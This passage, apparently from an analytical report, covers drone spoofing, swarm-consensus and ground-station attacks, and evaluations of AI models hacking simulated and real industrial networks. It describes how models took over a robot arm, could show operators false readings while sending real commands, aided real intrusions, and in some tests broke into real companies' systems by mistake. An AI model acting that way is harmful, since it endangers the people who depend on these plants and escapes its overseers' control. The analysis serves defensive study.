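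The drone's good condition suggests that it came down fairly gently, but that could also have happened after a malfunction. Iran's account remains possible but unproven, so the Texas test is a better starting point for the history of drone spoofing. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) calls it the first unequivocal demonstration.

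### Spoofing across a region

Armies now spoof satellite signals over whole regions. Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO*, reports that Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters in Kaliningrad in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025. Lithuania blames spoofing for sending Ukrainian strike drones into NATO airspace.

The transmitters reportedly reach 450 km, but the Earth's curvature blocks their signal from low-flying drones at that distance. A transmitter on a 100-meter mast can reach a drone flying at 100 meters only within about 80 km. To receive the signal 450 km away, an aircraft would have to fly at an altitude of nearly 10 km.

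Spoofing a large area also gives operators only coarse control. They can push drones off course without being able to choose where they come down. The Texas team found that fine control requires knowing a drone's exact position, which these operators probably don't know for each drone they affect.

### Through one drone to the control station

Attackers who take over a ground station can send commands from the operator's own computer. Cryptographically signing commands doesn't stop them, because the station holds the signing keys.

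An attacker might get in by infecting the drone's ground station with malicious software, as criminals do with other computers. Security Affairs' *Hacking drones by exploiting design flaws* describes earlier research in which such software could tap into the station's link with the drone.

In a talk in Prague in October 2026, Aleks (2026), a researcher at the security company ASEC, showed how an attacker could use one infected drone to break into the station that controls it, and from there reach the rest of the fleet. A station constantly receives data from its drones, such as their position and battery level. If its software doesn't check that data properly, a malicious message can make the station run the attacker's code.

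Aleks audited six popular programs for controlling drones or relaying their messages, including Mission Planner and QGroundControl, and found the same misplaced trust in all of them. The audit produced 14 findings, including two complete methods of running code on the operator's computer. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station*, points out that an infected drone could also attack other drones directly, since they already accept its messages.

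The attacker must first infect one drone, which could be done through an unsigned command link, a tampered update or brief physical access. The findings also come from auditing software, which is weaker evidence than breaking into a working fleet. Even so, they are a good reason to treat data from drones as untrusted, especially when one station supervises a hundred of them.

### One drone that never turns

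Drones in a swarm usually have no single leader. Each one measures its position and speed, sends them to its neighbors, and adjusts its own flight to theirs.

If each drone sets its heading to the average of its own and its neighbors' headings, the whole group can come to fly in the same direction without central control. Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003) studied this rule in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*.

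The weakness is that a drone that never changes its heading draws all the others to it. Suppose nine drones are flying north and a tenth, which an attacker controls, always reports a heading of due east, or 90°. Every drone receives every other drone's messages. If the nine have heading x, their next heading is

(9x + 90) / 10

The angle between the nine drones' heading and the tenth's therefore shrinks by 10% each round, to 90 × 0.9^k degrees after k rounds. After ten rounds, the nine have turned about 59° toward the east. After 43 rounds, they are within one degree of the tenth drone's heading, which would take just over four seconds at ten rounds per second.

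*Robust Consensus in Distributed Networks using Total Variation* (2013) shows that this holds for networks in general. Even one stubborn member determines where the group ends up, whatever values the others start with, as long as its fixed value can reach them all, directly or through neighbors. If several stubborn members have different values, the group may never agree.

Under this rule, one hijacked drone lets the attacker influence the direction of nine others without breaking into them. Real swarms are harder to steer because their software also guides them around obstacles and toward a destination.

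A better rule makes each drone less sensitive to extreme values. If each of the nine drones ignores the highest and lowest headings it receives, the false 90° has no effect and they keep flying north. *A Resilient Convex Combination for consensus-based distributed algorithms* (2018) tested a more general version in a simulated network of 11 members, two of them malicious. Ordinary averaging failed, but with the new rule the nine normal members reached agreement, because each moved only to points certain to lie within the range of the normal members' values.

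### How many liars can a swarm tolerate?

A hijacked drone can also send different values to different neighbors. *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (2020) calls such a drone "Byzantine" and uses "malicious" only for one that sends everyone the same false value. Byzantine drones are harder to handle, but the attack is also harder to carry out if the drones broadcast by radio and all receive the same transmission.

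The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), a classic paper on how computers can agree when some of them send false messages. Suppose drone A leads and drones B and C follow. B receives "turn left" from A, but C reports that A's order was "turn right". B can't tell whether C's report is false or A sent contradictory orders, because it receives the same messages in both cases. B has to obey A, in case C's report is false. By the same reasoning, C has to obey A if it received "turn right". So if A sent contradictory orders, B turns left and C turns right.

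A fourth drone solves the problem. The three followers share what they received from A and go with the majority. If A is honest and one follower lies, each honest follower still has two correct reports out of three. If A is the liar, the three followers are honest and have the same three reports, so they make the same choice.

In general, n drones that exchange unsigned messages can guarantee agreement despite f liars only if

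n ≥ 3f + 1

A swarm of ten drones can therefore tolerate at most three that send false information. Lamport and colleagues showed that the same limit applies even if the drones only need to agree approximately, such as on headings within a few degrees of each other.

Reaching the limit takes many messages. With ten drones, up to three of them lying, the original method needs 9 + 72 + 504 + 3,024 = 3,609 messages to agree on a single value from one drone. Later methods need far fewer, but small drones with limited radio capacity still have a reason to use simpler rules.

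Signatures remove the limit. If every order carries a signature that nobody else can forge, C can't fake a "turn right" order from A. If A signs two conflicting orders, B and C can compare them, see that A is faulty and follow a default rule. Three drones can then cope with one faulty drone among them, and Lamport and colleagues proved that agreement is possible with any number of faulty members.

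But a signature proves only who sent a message. A hijacked drone can sign a false position and lead the other drones to agree on a wrong value.

Neither the bound on faulty drones nor signatures help when all ten drones run the same compromised software, because all ten then become faulty at once. They may all hold valid keys and agree on the destination the attacker chose.

### Crashing one drone by deceiving another

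In the most detailed recent experiment, reported in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) shifted the GPS position of one drone in a simulated swarm by 5 or 10 meters and looked for cases in which a different drone crashed. The experiment needed no hijacked drone or false signatures.

The attack exploits a conflict between the swarm's goals. Each drone has to head for the destination, avoid collisions and stay close to the others. In one example, the fifth drone of a swarm is passing to the right of an obstacle when the attacker uses spoofing to shift the position of the fourth. This widens the gap between the two drones, so the rule for staying close steers the fifth back toward the fourth. That rule outweighs the one for avoiding obstacles, and the fifth drone hits the obstacle. The spoofed drone flies on undamaged, so investigators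 may mistakenly look for the fault in the drone that crashed.

Timing is critical. If the false signal is too brief, the drone still passes on the right, and if it lasts too long, the drone passes safely on the left. The researchers wrote a program that searched for the right drone, moment and duration, and ran 100 missions with each combination of swarm size and GPS error. For one widely cited control method, it found a working attack in these shares of missions:

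| GPS error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 meters | 21% | 36% | 54% |
| 10 meters | 49% | 59% | 74% |

None of these missions had a collision without the attack. Larger swarms were more vulnerable because they were denser. The program found no successful attacks against a second control method, but an improved version had average success rates of 60.2% for one method and 86.5% for the other. Its successes included both collisions and drones that stopped making progress.

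An error of 5 or 10 meters is hard to detect because many defenses ignore errors that small to avoid false alarms. But a real attacker would have a lower chance of success than the percentages suggest. The program typically needed about 6 to 13 simulated attempts to find an attack that worked, and a real attacker might get only one. With five drones and a 10-meter error, choosing the drone and timing at random succeeded in 8% of missions, compared with 49% for the program.

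The attacker in the study also knew the route, the obstacle's position and the control method, and could deceive one drone without affecting its neighbors. The researchers changed the GPS readings in software instead of transmitting false signals, and the simulated drones had no cameras to help them avoid obstacles. A successful attack caused a crash but did not give the attacker control of the swarm.

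No hostile takeover of an operational drone swarm is publicly known. In the known cases of interference, the drones crashed or were disabled. Yao and colleagues cite a light show in Hong Kong where GPS jamming caused 46 drones to crash. Ruitenberg (2025), in *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm*, describes a weapon that disabled several drones at once without taking control of them. The lack of known takeovers is weak evidence that swarms are secure, because few armies have used drones that truly coordinate among themselves, and an army that hijacked an enemy's swarm would have good reason to keep it secret.

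### Flying without radio

The simplest defense against jamming is to replace the radio link with a cable. In Ukraine, both sides fly attack drones that unreel a hair-thin optical fiber behind them. The fiber carries video and commands as light, so radio jamming doesn't affect them and an outsider can't send false commands by radio. But the drone has to carry the spool, and the fiber can snag or break and limits the drone's range, often to 10 or 20 km. An attacker who has hacked the pilot's computer can still send commands through the fiber.

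A fiber doesn't provide a drone with its position. Inertial navigation estimates position without outside signals by adding up the drone's movements from a known starting point, but its errors grow quickly. Even with accelerometers ten times as accurate as the ones in the earlier example, the estimate would be off by 180 meters after ten minutes. That may be accurate enough to cross a jammed area, but not to hit a particular truck.

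Cameras can correct the drift. Wilson and Donnelly's *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare* describes drones that track how the scene below them moves, or compare the terrain with stored data. These methods work without satellites, but they can fail in darkness, fog or snow, or over open water.

Satellite operators can also make their signals harder to forge. Europe's Galileo satellites now digitally sign the navigation data in their civil signals, which is close to what Shepard and colleagues recommended for GPS in 2012. An attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay.

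Onboard autonomy adds further protection because the drone doesn't need a pilot for the last part of the flight. According to Wilson and Donnelly, Ukrainian pilots fly to the area by hand and draw a box around the target on their screen. The software then steers the drone to it without GPS or a video link. They report that the United States and Germany supplied 33,000 kits of one such type. That is less than 1% of the 4.5 million first-person-view drones that Ukraine planned to buy in 2025.

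Attackers cannot take over an autonomous drone by radio, but they can still mislead it in other ways. If the drone finds its target by camera, for example, a printed pattern can keep its software from recognizing a tank.

Tampering with a drone's software or targeting model would be worse than jamming it. A jammer affects only the drones within its range while it is switched on, but an altered model affects every drone its owner installs it on. Wilson and Donnelly describe a hypothetical intruder who subtly changes a swarm's targeting model so that the swarm attacks civilian infrastructure instead of military targets. A pilot watching the video could notice the mistake and break off the attack, but no one can call back a drone that flies without a link.

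Owners can sign the model files, as manufacturers sign updates, and check the signatures before each flight. Testing the model on sample pictures is less reliable because it could miss a backdoor like the one in the robot's planner.

A separate device could also limit where and for how long the weapon is armed. The time limit is more robust because it needs only a clock inside the drone, while the location limit relies on location data that a spoofer can falsify.

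## Why are physical attacks hard to carry out, and what does AI change?

Breaking into a plant's network is only the start of a physical attack. The Triton intruders reached a refinery's safety system but caused nothing worse than two shutdowns. The work after the break-in is slow and takes several kinds of expertise, so an AI that did it well would remove much of the difficulty. There is strong evidence that AI has become very good at breaking into networks, but much less evidence about how well it does the later work.

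### Access is not yet a weapon

An intruder who takes over the chemical tank's controller sees a list of numbered values that change every second, with nothing to show which one is the steam valve or what is in the tank. To do harm on purpose, they need to know that 90 °C ruins the batch, how fast the tank heats up and how much pressure it can hold. Some of that is in the plant's drawings, and only its engineers know the rest. To rupture the tank, the intruder also has to defeat the safety system.

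Timing is harder for an army than for a vandal, who can ruin whichever batch is convenient. A general who wants a factory stopped on the morning of an offensive needs the attack to work that morning. The intruder therefore has to get in early and keep access without being noticed, possibly for years, even as staff change passwords and replace computers for unrelated reasons.

If such a change has a 3% chance of locking the intruder out each month, the chance of still having access after two years is 0.97^24, or about 48%. If the plan requires ten plants to fail at the same moment, the chance that the intruder still has access to all ten is about 1 in 1,500.

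### Speed, intensity and control

*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) argues that hackers face a trade-off between speed (how soon an operation produces its effect), intensity (how much harm it does) and control (how well the attackers can determine what happens). Getting more of one usually means getting less of the other two. Attackers in a hurry have little time to learn how a plant works, so the effect is weaker or less predictable. Attackers who want more damage need deeper access, which takes longer and gives the defenders more chances to find them. Maschmeyer tested the theory on Russia's operations against Ukraine and found that the operations were of limited use.

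Stuxnet fits the theory well. Its developers prioritized control, so the attack took years of work and damaged only about a tenth of the centrifuges at Natanz. Even that control was imperfect, since the malware spread far beyond the plant to other computers, where security researchers found it.

The October 2026 attack on French freezers fits less well. It was fast, at least on the night, and the attackers had little control over the results. The theory suggests that they should have lost intensity too. They did at each shop, but the total loss may have reached tens of millions of euros. Attackers who don't care which sites they hit can make up in numbers what each hit lacks in force. (Nobody has said publicly how long the preparations took, so the attack may have been slower than it looked.)

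Water utilities are exposed to the same approach. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) analyzes a campaign against industrial control systems reachable from the internet. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* that attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states over six months, causing flooding and loss of pressure.

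Two cases are too few to show whether the trade-off holds in general. Healey (2022) objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”* that Maschmeyer had overlooked several factors when he judged cyber operations to be of little practical use. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that the trade-off affects any operation that relies on secretly exploiting someone else's system, and that such operations work less well the more important and urgent the goal is. The freezer attack doesn't contradict this, because nothing urgent seems to have depended on it.

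### Was human labor the limit?

Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, agree that cyberattacks have disappointed but give a different reason. They think cyber operations are limited by how fast analysts can study targets, how fast programmers can write attacks, and how many operations a team can run at once. If they are right, AI can lift these limits by doing the work of the analysts and programmers.

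One proposed answer to the problem of lost access is an AI system that constantly monitors the target and adapts to every change. In the ten-plant example, suppose an AI agent that gets locked out can break back in within a week. The attacker then has access to each plant more than 99% of the time, and the chance of having access to all ten on the chosen morning rises from 1 in 1,500 to about 93%. But the agent would have to break back in about seven times in total over the two years. If each break-in has a 5% chance of being noticed, there is a 30% chance that somebody notices at least one and warns the other plants.

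Bahrami and colleagues make a similar argument about secrecy. An attacker who reveals a flaw can usually no longer use it, because the defender fixes it. If an AI system keeps finding new flaws, losing one hardly matters, and a government could threaten an enemy without revealing which flaw it would use. Bahrami and colleagues think AI also weakens Maschmeyer's trade-off, but they leave open whether the trade-off disappears entirely.

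Part of the disagreement about speed comes from when each side starts counting. Maschmeyer counts from the start of an operation, including preparation, while Bahrami and colleagues count from the order to strike, after preparation is complete. An implant that took three years to place and works within a minute is slow by Maschmeyer's measure but fast by theirs.

The weak point of Bahrami and colleagues' argument is its evidence, and they concede that no complete public example of an AI-enabled strategic campaign exists. Their best cases are operations against Iran that they attribute to Israel. Hackers disabled about 80% of Iran's more than 4,300 gas stations in October 2021, and about 70% in December 2023, after Iran had two years to improve its defenses. But the AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the best models could barely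 complete beginner-level hacking tasks as recently as 2024. Human teams must therefore have done nearly all the work at the gas stations, which suggests that human labor was less of a limit than Bahrami and colleagues think. The attacks also hit payment systems and are not known to have damaged any pumps.

Several of the paper's authors have a professional stake in the subject. Bahrami works for Dreadnode, which builds AI hacking agents, and Chang for Cisco, which sells security products.

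### Attack speed and repair speed

People usually assume that the effects of hacking are temporary, because the victim can restart the computers and restore the data. Bahrami and colleagues answer that temporary damage becomes lasting if it arrives faster than anyone can repair it. They compare the speed of attack, V_a, with the speed of recovery, V_r. If V_a is higher, the backlog after t days is

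(V_a − V_r) × t

Suppose attackers disable 12 machines a day and crews repair 8. The backlog grows by 4 a day and reaches 120 machines after 30 days, even though every machine can be repaired. If the attack stopped then, the crews would need another 15 days to clear the backlog.

The formula assumes that the attackers never run out of targets. Suppose only 300 machines have the flaw, and each repair removes it. The attackers run out of targets after 25 days, when the backlog is 100, and the crews finish on day 38. If AI doubles the speed of attack to 24 machines a day, the backlog peaks at 200 after 12.5 days, but the crews still finish on day 38 because they have the same 300 machines to repair. If repairs leave the flaw in place, the attackers can disable the same machines again, and at the original speed all 300 are out of action after 75 days. Whether repairs remove the flaw therefore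 matters more than the attackers' speed.

Even a human team could destroy some equipment faster than it can be replaced. In the 2007 Aurora test, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator with a cyberattack that repeatedly connected it to the grid out of sync. Bahrami and colleagues imagine an AI carrying out similar attacks across a region while operators struggle to tell them from ordinary faults. They put the wait for a replacement extra-high-voltage transformer at 18 months to three years, so destroying several in one night would cause a long shortage without any further attacks. Destroying them would be difficult, however, and nobody has tested the regional scenario at scale.

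Bahrami and colleagues also say that the comparison lets cyberattacks and bombing be measured on the same scale, with AI benchmarks supplying the speed of attack. That seems premature, because a benchmark measures the share of tasks a model completes or how long those tasks would take a person. Converting either figure into machines disabled per day requires knowing how often a break-in leads to damage, and that number is missing.

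### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated networks. One network, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company with good security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives AISI's latest results. The table also includes earlier results from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

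| Simulated network | Model | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 (3 of 10 in a later report) |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026, and GPT-5.5 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
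| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Progress has been fast. In April, the best model usually failed against a weak network, and by November another model was beating a strong network every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost only $168, so a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 runs.

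The conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI attacker similarly took over two simulated networks when nobody defended them.

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, found that its countermeasures cut the success of autonomous AI attackers by more than 95%, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. Booz Allen sells such products, so the figure needs independent confirmation. Even if the figure is right, an attacker whose success rate falls from 100% to 5% still has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries, though defenders would probably notice some of the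 failures.

AI agents can hack real systems as well as simulated ones, and some have broken into real companies' systems by mistake during tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware in which the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, but none in the top category, "Elite".

Cooling Tower is the AISI test most relevant to factories, and its results are the hardest to interpret. In April, Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial part, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version got through both parts in 3 of 10 attempts. An attacker who needs to get into one particular plant would want better odds, but one willing to attack any plant could try a hundred equally weak ones and expect to get into about 30.

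Skill at hacking office networks also helps in attacking factories, because many factory networks are poorly separated from office networks. The security company Forescout found that only 13% of operational technology (OT) network segments were fully isolated (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*).

### A test that moved a robot arm

Pogorelec reports that Booz Allen also tested AI models on real industrial equipment. Its laboratory in Virginia imitates a manufacturing plant and has hundreds of devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robot arm. The operators told the models where the networks began and ended but gave them no engineering documents. The models achieved all eight goals Booz Allen set. In the last test, a model found the robot arm, took control and moved it. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge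 of the network to the part that runs the machines.

One model found a single gateway with open connections to fourteen industrial devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. According to its output, the model could send the devices real commands while showing the operators false information, as Stuxnet's developers did.

The models mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' normal commands, which a skilled engineer could also have used. They saved time, because a single run did work that would otherwise take several specialists days. Some defenses worked, at least for a while. One controller initially refused a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models also had to get a person's approval before doing anything physical.

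This is the best public evidence that AI can get from an office network to a moving machine. But the goal was only to move the arm. Making it hurt someone, or ruin a product without anybody noticing, would take more knowledge of what the arm was used for.

### AI in real intrusions

The clearest real case of AI helping an attacker toward industrial equipment comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker targeted nine Mexican government organizations and a water utility, according to TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks*. Pogorelec reports that the attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks, and that the AI identified a water management system as a way toward the operational technology. Dragos, which investigated, found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. The AI reduced the time and expertise needed to find the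 target and plan an approach, but it did not invent a new kind of attack. TeckNexus calls the case a turning point, which is an overstatement because the attacker apparently never reached the control systems.

Bahrami and colleagues describe a longer campaign in Vietnam. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, attributed it to a Chinese group that used Claude for nine months in nearly every phase of its attacks on telecommunications companies, government databases and systems for managing agriculture. The campaign shows that AI can support a long operation against important infrastructure, but Anthropic judged that the purpose was spying, and there is no sign that the group tried to break anything.

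Several groups of intruders are also working on the harder part of an attack by studying control loops and stealing plant configuration files and alarm data, Dragos reported, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. An intruder who has the files still has to understand them and get past the safety system, so Dragos exaggerated when it called this "the removal of the last practical barrier" to causing physical harm. Another security company, Waterfall, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget. Many of these were presumably shutdowns in which nothing broke.

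According to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, CISA says AI attack agents change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. The Mexican case and the Booz Allen test both support this. That is only mildly reassuring, because the freezer attackers didn't need new tactics.

### What a network test leaves out

An AI can attack a copy of a computer thousands of times and learn from each failure, but it can't do that with someone else's chemical tank. Suppose an intruder has to try ten valve settings to learn how the tank behaves, and the temperature takes 40 minutes to settle after each one. If a human expert then needs an hour to study each result, the work takes 16 hours and 40 minutes. An AI that needs one minute per result still takes 6 hours and 50 minutes, which is only about 2.4 times as fast, because it can't shorten the wait for the temperature to settle. During those hours,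 an operator may notice the temperature changes and investigate.

The intruder could practice on a simulation instead, but a simulation includes only the physics its designers put in. A real valve may stick, or a pipe may be weaker than the drawing shows. Stuxnet's developers are widely reported to have tested the malware on real centrifuges of the same type, which few attackers could do.

None of the tests above required a model to damage a physical process, recognize a dangerous state from sensor readings alone, or defeat a safety device that isn't connected to the network. The last task may be impossible for any hacker, human or AI, if the device is a spring-loaded valve.

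### One robot model, many old plants

A mass-produced robot is easier to practice on than a one-of-a-kind plant. An attacker can buy one, test the attack in a garage until it works, and then use it on every robot with the same hardware and software. If developing a physical attack takes 1,000 hours of expert work, using it on 10,000 identical robots brings that down to six minutes per robot. Developing attacks for 100 different plants would take 100,000 hours, which is more than almost any team could manage.

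This variety has protected old plants, many of which have equipment from several decades and manufacturers. AI could weaken that protection. If it did nine-tenths of the work, attacking the hundred plants would take 10,000 hours of expert labor, or about five people working for a year. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at Gartner, warns in TechTarget's article that AI can take in public technical drawings and process manuals, so anyone determined enough can learn about control loops. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports on tests showing that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on controllers that water utilities use.

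Nine-tenths is probably too high for the oldest plants. A controller's manual explains how to program it, but not what a particular plant has connected to it. The plant's drawings may exist only on paper, or be out of date because someone has since moved a pipe. Some valves have no motor, so a person has to turn them by hand.

Robots of the same model are therefore easier to target with a reusable attack, with or without AI. An attack that makes a robot drop what it is holding will transfer well to the others, but the robots work in different rooms, so one that depends on where the furniture is won't. The manufacturer can also protect every robot with a single update, which isn't possible for the owners of a hundred different plants.

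### Finding and fixing flaws

Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws first. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 86% of the flaws the organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code and fixed 68%. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in the database program SQLite that only attackers had known about, and the process from detection to repair took 48 hours. Bahrami and colleagues cite both cases as the main counterargument to their thesis.

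In a series of hackathons, AI helped British government staff find 407 security problems in public government code, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*. The government's AI Security Institute also spent two weeks using AI models to look for mistakes in the setup of its research platform, and found and fixed several.

Bahrami and colleagues still expect attackers to benefit more for now, because an attacker needs only one way in while the defender has to protect them all, and because attackers can use AI without waiting for procurement or compliance checks. Their argument is more convincing for factories than for office software. If a plant installs updates only during a yearly maintenance shutdown, a flaw discovered at a random time stays open for six months on average, even if AI writes the repair in an hour. Discontinued products,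 like many of the freezer controllers, may never get a repair.

Owners can take a controller off the public internet without waiting for a fix, and Ampyx Cyber calls the length of this exposure the one timeline they control. Disconnecting the controllers would have protected most of the freezers. It helps less against an attacker who comes in through the office network, but that network consists mostly of ordinary computers, which owners can update quickly.

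## How does hijacking change the question of who attacked?

When a machine hurts someone, investigators have to answer four separate questions: which machine did the harm, who commanded it, which state or group backed that person, and whether they intended the harm.

If radar tracks a missile back to an army base, the location shows which government's soldiers fired it, and the flight path is evidence of what they were aiming at. Tracing a hijacked machine back to where it started identifies only the machine and its owner.

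Even a missile strike can be blamed on the wrong country. In November 2022, during a Russian attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and early reports blamed Russia. Poland and NATO concluded that Ukraine's air defenses had probably fired it. Both sides used this type of Soviet-designed missile, so the type alone did not show who had launched it.

### How investigators attribute an attack

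*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), by the cyberwar skeptic Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, divides attribution into three levels. At the tactical level, investigators work out how the intrusion happened, using traces such as malicious code, server addresses and the hours the intruders worked. At the operational level, they combine those traces to judge what the attackers were after and how much skill and money they had. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why. They can check their findings at each level against the others. If the code looks like a criminal gang's but the victims had nothing worth stealing, someone else may have used the gang's code.

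Rid and Buchanan argued that attribution is a matter of degree. Its quality depends on the investigators' skill, the time they have and the mistakes the attackers make. How hard a government tries depends on what is at stake.

Recent cases still follow this pattern. France took 28 days to blame Iran for the October freezer attack, and the US made its charges over Triton public more than four years after that attack. Investigators agree that Russia attacked Poland's energy sites but disagree about which Russian agency gave the commands.

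A claim of responsibility is weak evidence, as the disputed claims about the November freezer attacks showed. AFP's *Iran-linked group claims hack of FBI drones* reports that in June 2026 a group called Handala said it had been accessing FBI drones for months, and published footage as proof. The monitoring group SITE found that one video was a software company's 2024 advertisement about surveying tornado damage. A group like this could also take credit for a robot that had malfunctioned.

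### What a crash adds and what it destroys

A purely digital break-in leaves only data, which an intruder can forge or delete. A crash also leaves wreckage, with part numbers and damage that an engineer can examine, and there may be radar tracks and witnesses too.

Radio attacks leave nothing behind unless somebody records the signal, but recordings from several stations can show where the signal came from. If it reaches station A 100 microseconds later than station B, the transmitter must be 30 km farther from A than from B, and all the places that fit lie along a curve. Adding station C gives another curve, and the transmitter is where the two cross.

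A transmitter's location is most useful for identifying the attacker when one army controls the place. It would be hard to blame anyone but Russia for a transmitter on a Russian base, but one in a rented van could belong to almost anyone. The transmitter may also be in space. A study described in LRT's *Naujas tyrimas rodo, kad nuo 2019 m. GPS trikdžius Europoje lemia Rusijos* (2026) found that Russian satellites may have caused dozens of brief GPS disruptions across Europe since 2019.

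Physical attacks also destroy evidence. An explosion can wipe out the computer that stored the commands, and technicians rushing to fix a hospital freezer may erase whatever is left. The surviving records may be abroad. A driverless taxi's records are on its operator's servers, and a foreign maker may refuse to hand over a robot's records or may edit them first. When the maker is a suspect, as in Norway's worry about Chinese buses, investigators can't rely on its records to clear it.

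### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

In 2026, Ukrainian strike drones repeatedly came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, three NATO members that support Ukraine. Ukraine was then attacking Russian Baltic ports that handle nearly 40% of Russia's oil and gas exports, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026).

On March 25, drones that had flown through Russian airspace crashed in Latvia and Estonia, and one hit a power station chimney. Latvia's defense ministry suspected that Russian electronic warfare had misdirected them. The next day, a Telegram channel linked to the Kremlin claimed that the Baltic states had officially opened their airspace for Ukrainian attacks on Russia. DFRLab's *Russian narratives about Baltic drone incursions miss Europe, land in Global South* (2026) traces how Russian state television and senior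 officials repeated the claim. All three Baltic governments denied it.

The most damaging crash came on May 7, when two drones entered Latvia from Russia and hit an oil depot in Rēzekne, 40 km from the border. They damaged four empty storage tanks and injured nobody. Three days later, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and said Russia had deliberately diverted them from targets in Russia. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, called his statement the strongest public confirmation yet of the Russian tactic. Sybiha's admission that the drones were Ukrainian is credible because it was embarrassing. His claim that Russia diverted them is less credible, since Ukraine had an obvious motive to blame someone else for hitting a friendly country.

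On May 19, a Romanian F-16 on a NATO patrol shot down another drone over southern Estonia. According to The Aviationist's *Romanian F-16s Shoot Down Rogue Drone in Estonian Airspace* (2026), Estonia's military said the drone had come from Russian airspace and was probably Ukrainian, and reported heavy Russian jamming and GPS spoofing at the time. Ukraine apologized. It also said that Moscow was redirecting the drones on purpose, United24 Media (2026) reports. Estonia's defense minister, Hanno Pevkur, told Newsday (2026) that Estonia had repeatedly asked Ukraine to keep its routes as far from NATO territory as possible. His statement suggests that Ukraine's choice of route contributed to the incursion, even if Russian signals caused the drone's final turn.

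The same day, Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed, without evidence, that Ukrainian drone troops were already at Latvian bases. It warned that NATO membership would not protect Latvia from "just retribution".

On May 20, a drone alert in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, sent residents into shelters, closed the airport and emptied parliament. It was the city's first such alert since 2022, Livingstone reported. Belarus, Russia's ally, had warned Lithuania and Latvia that day about a drone that might be heading their way. According to Via Baltica (2026), nobody detected such a drone, and it is unclear whether the warning and the alert concerned the same object.

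The incidents continued in November, when at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states in one night and one of the drone warnings covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026).

### Did Russia mean to hit NATO countries?

Russia could have been steering the drones into NATO countries, or using false signals to protect its own ports without caring where the drones ended up. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said on May 22 that Russia was "guiding these drones to NATO territory", according to European Pravda's *Estonian foreign minister* (2026).

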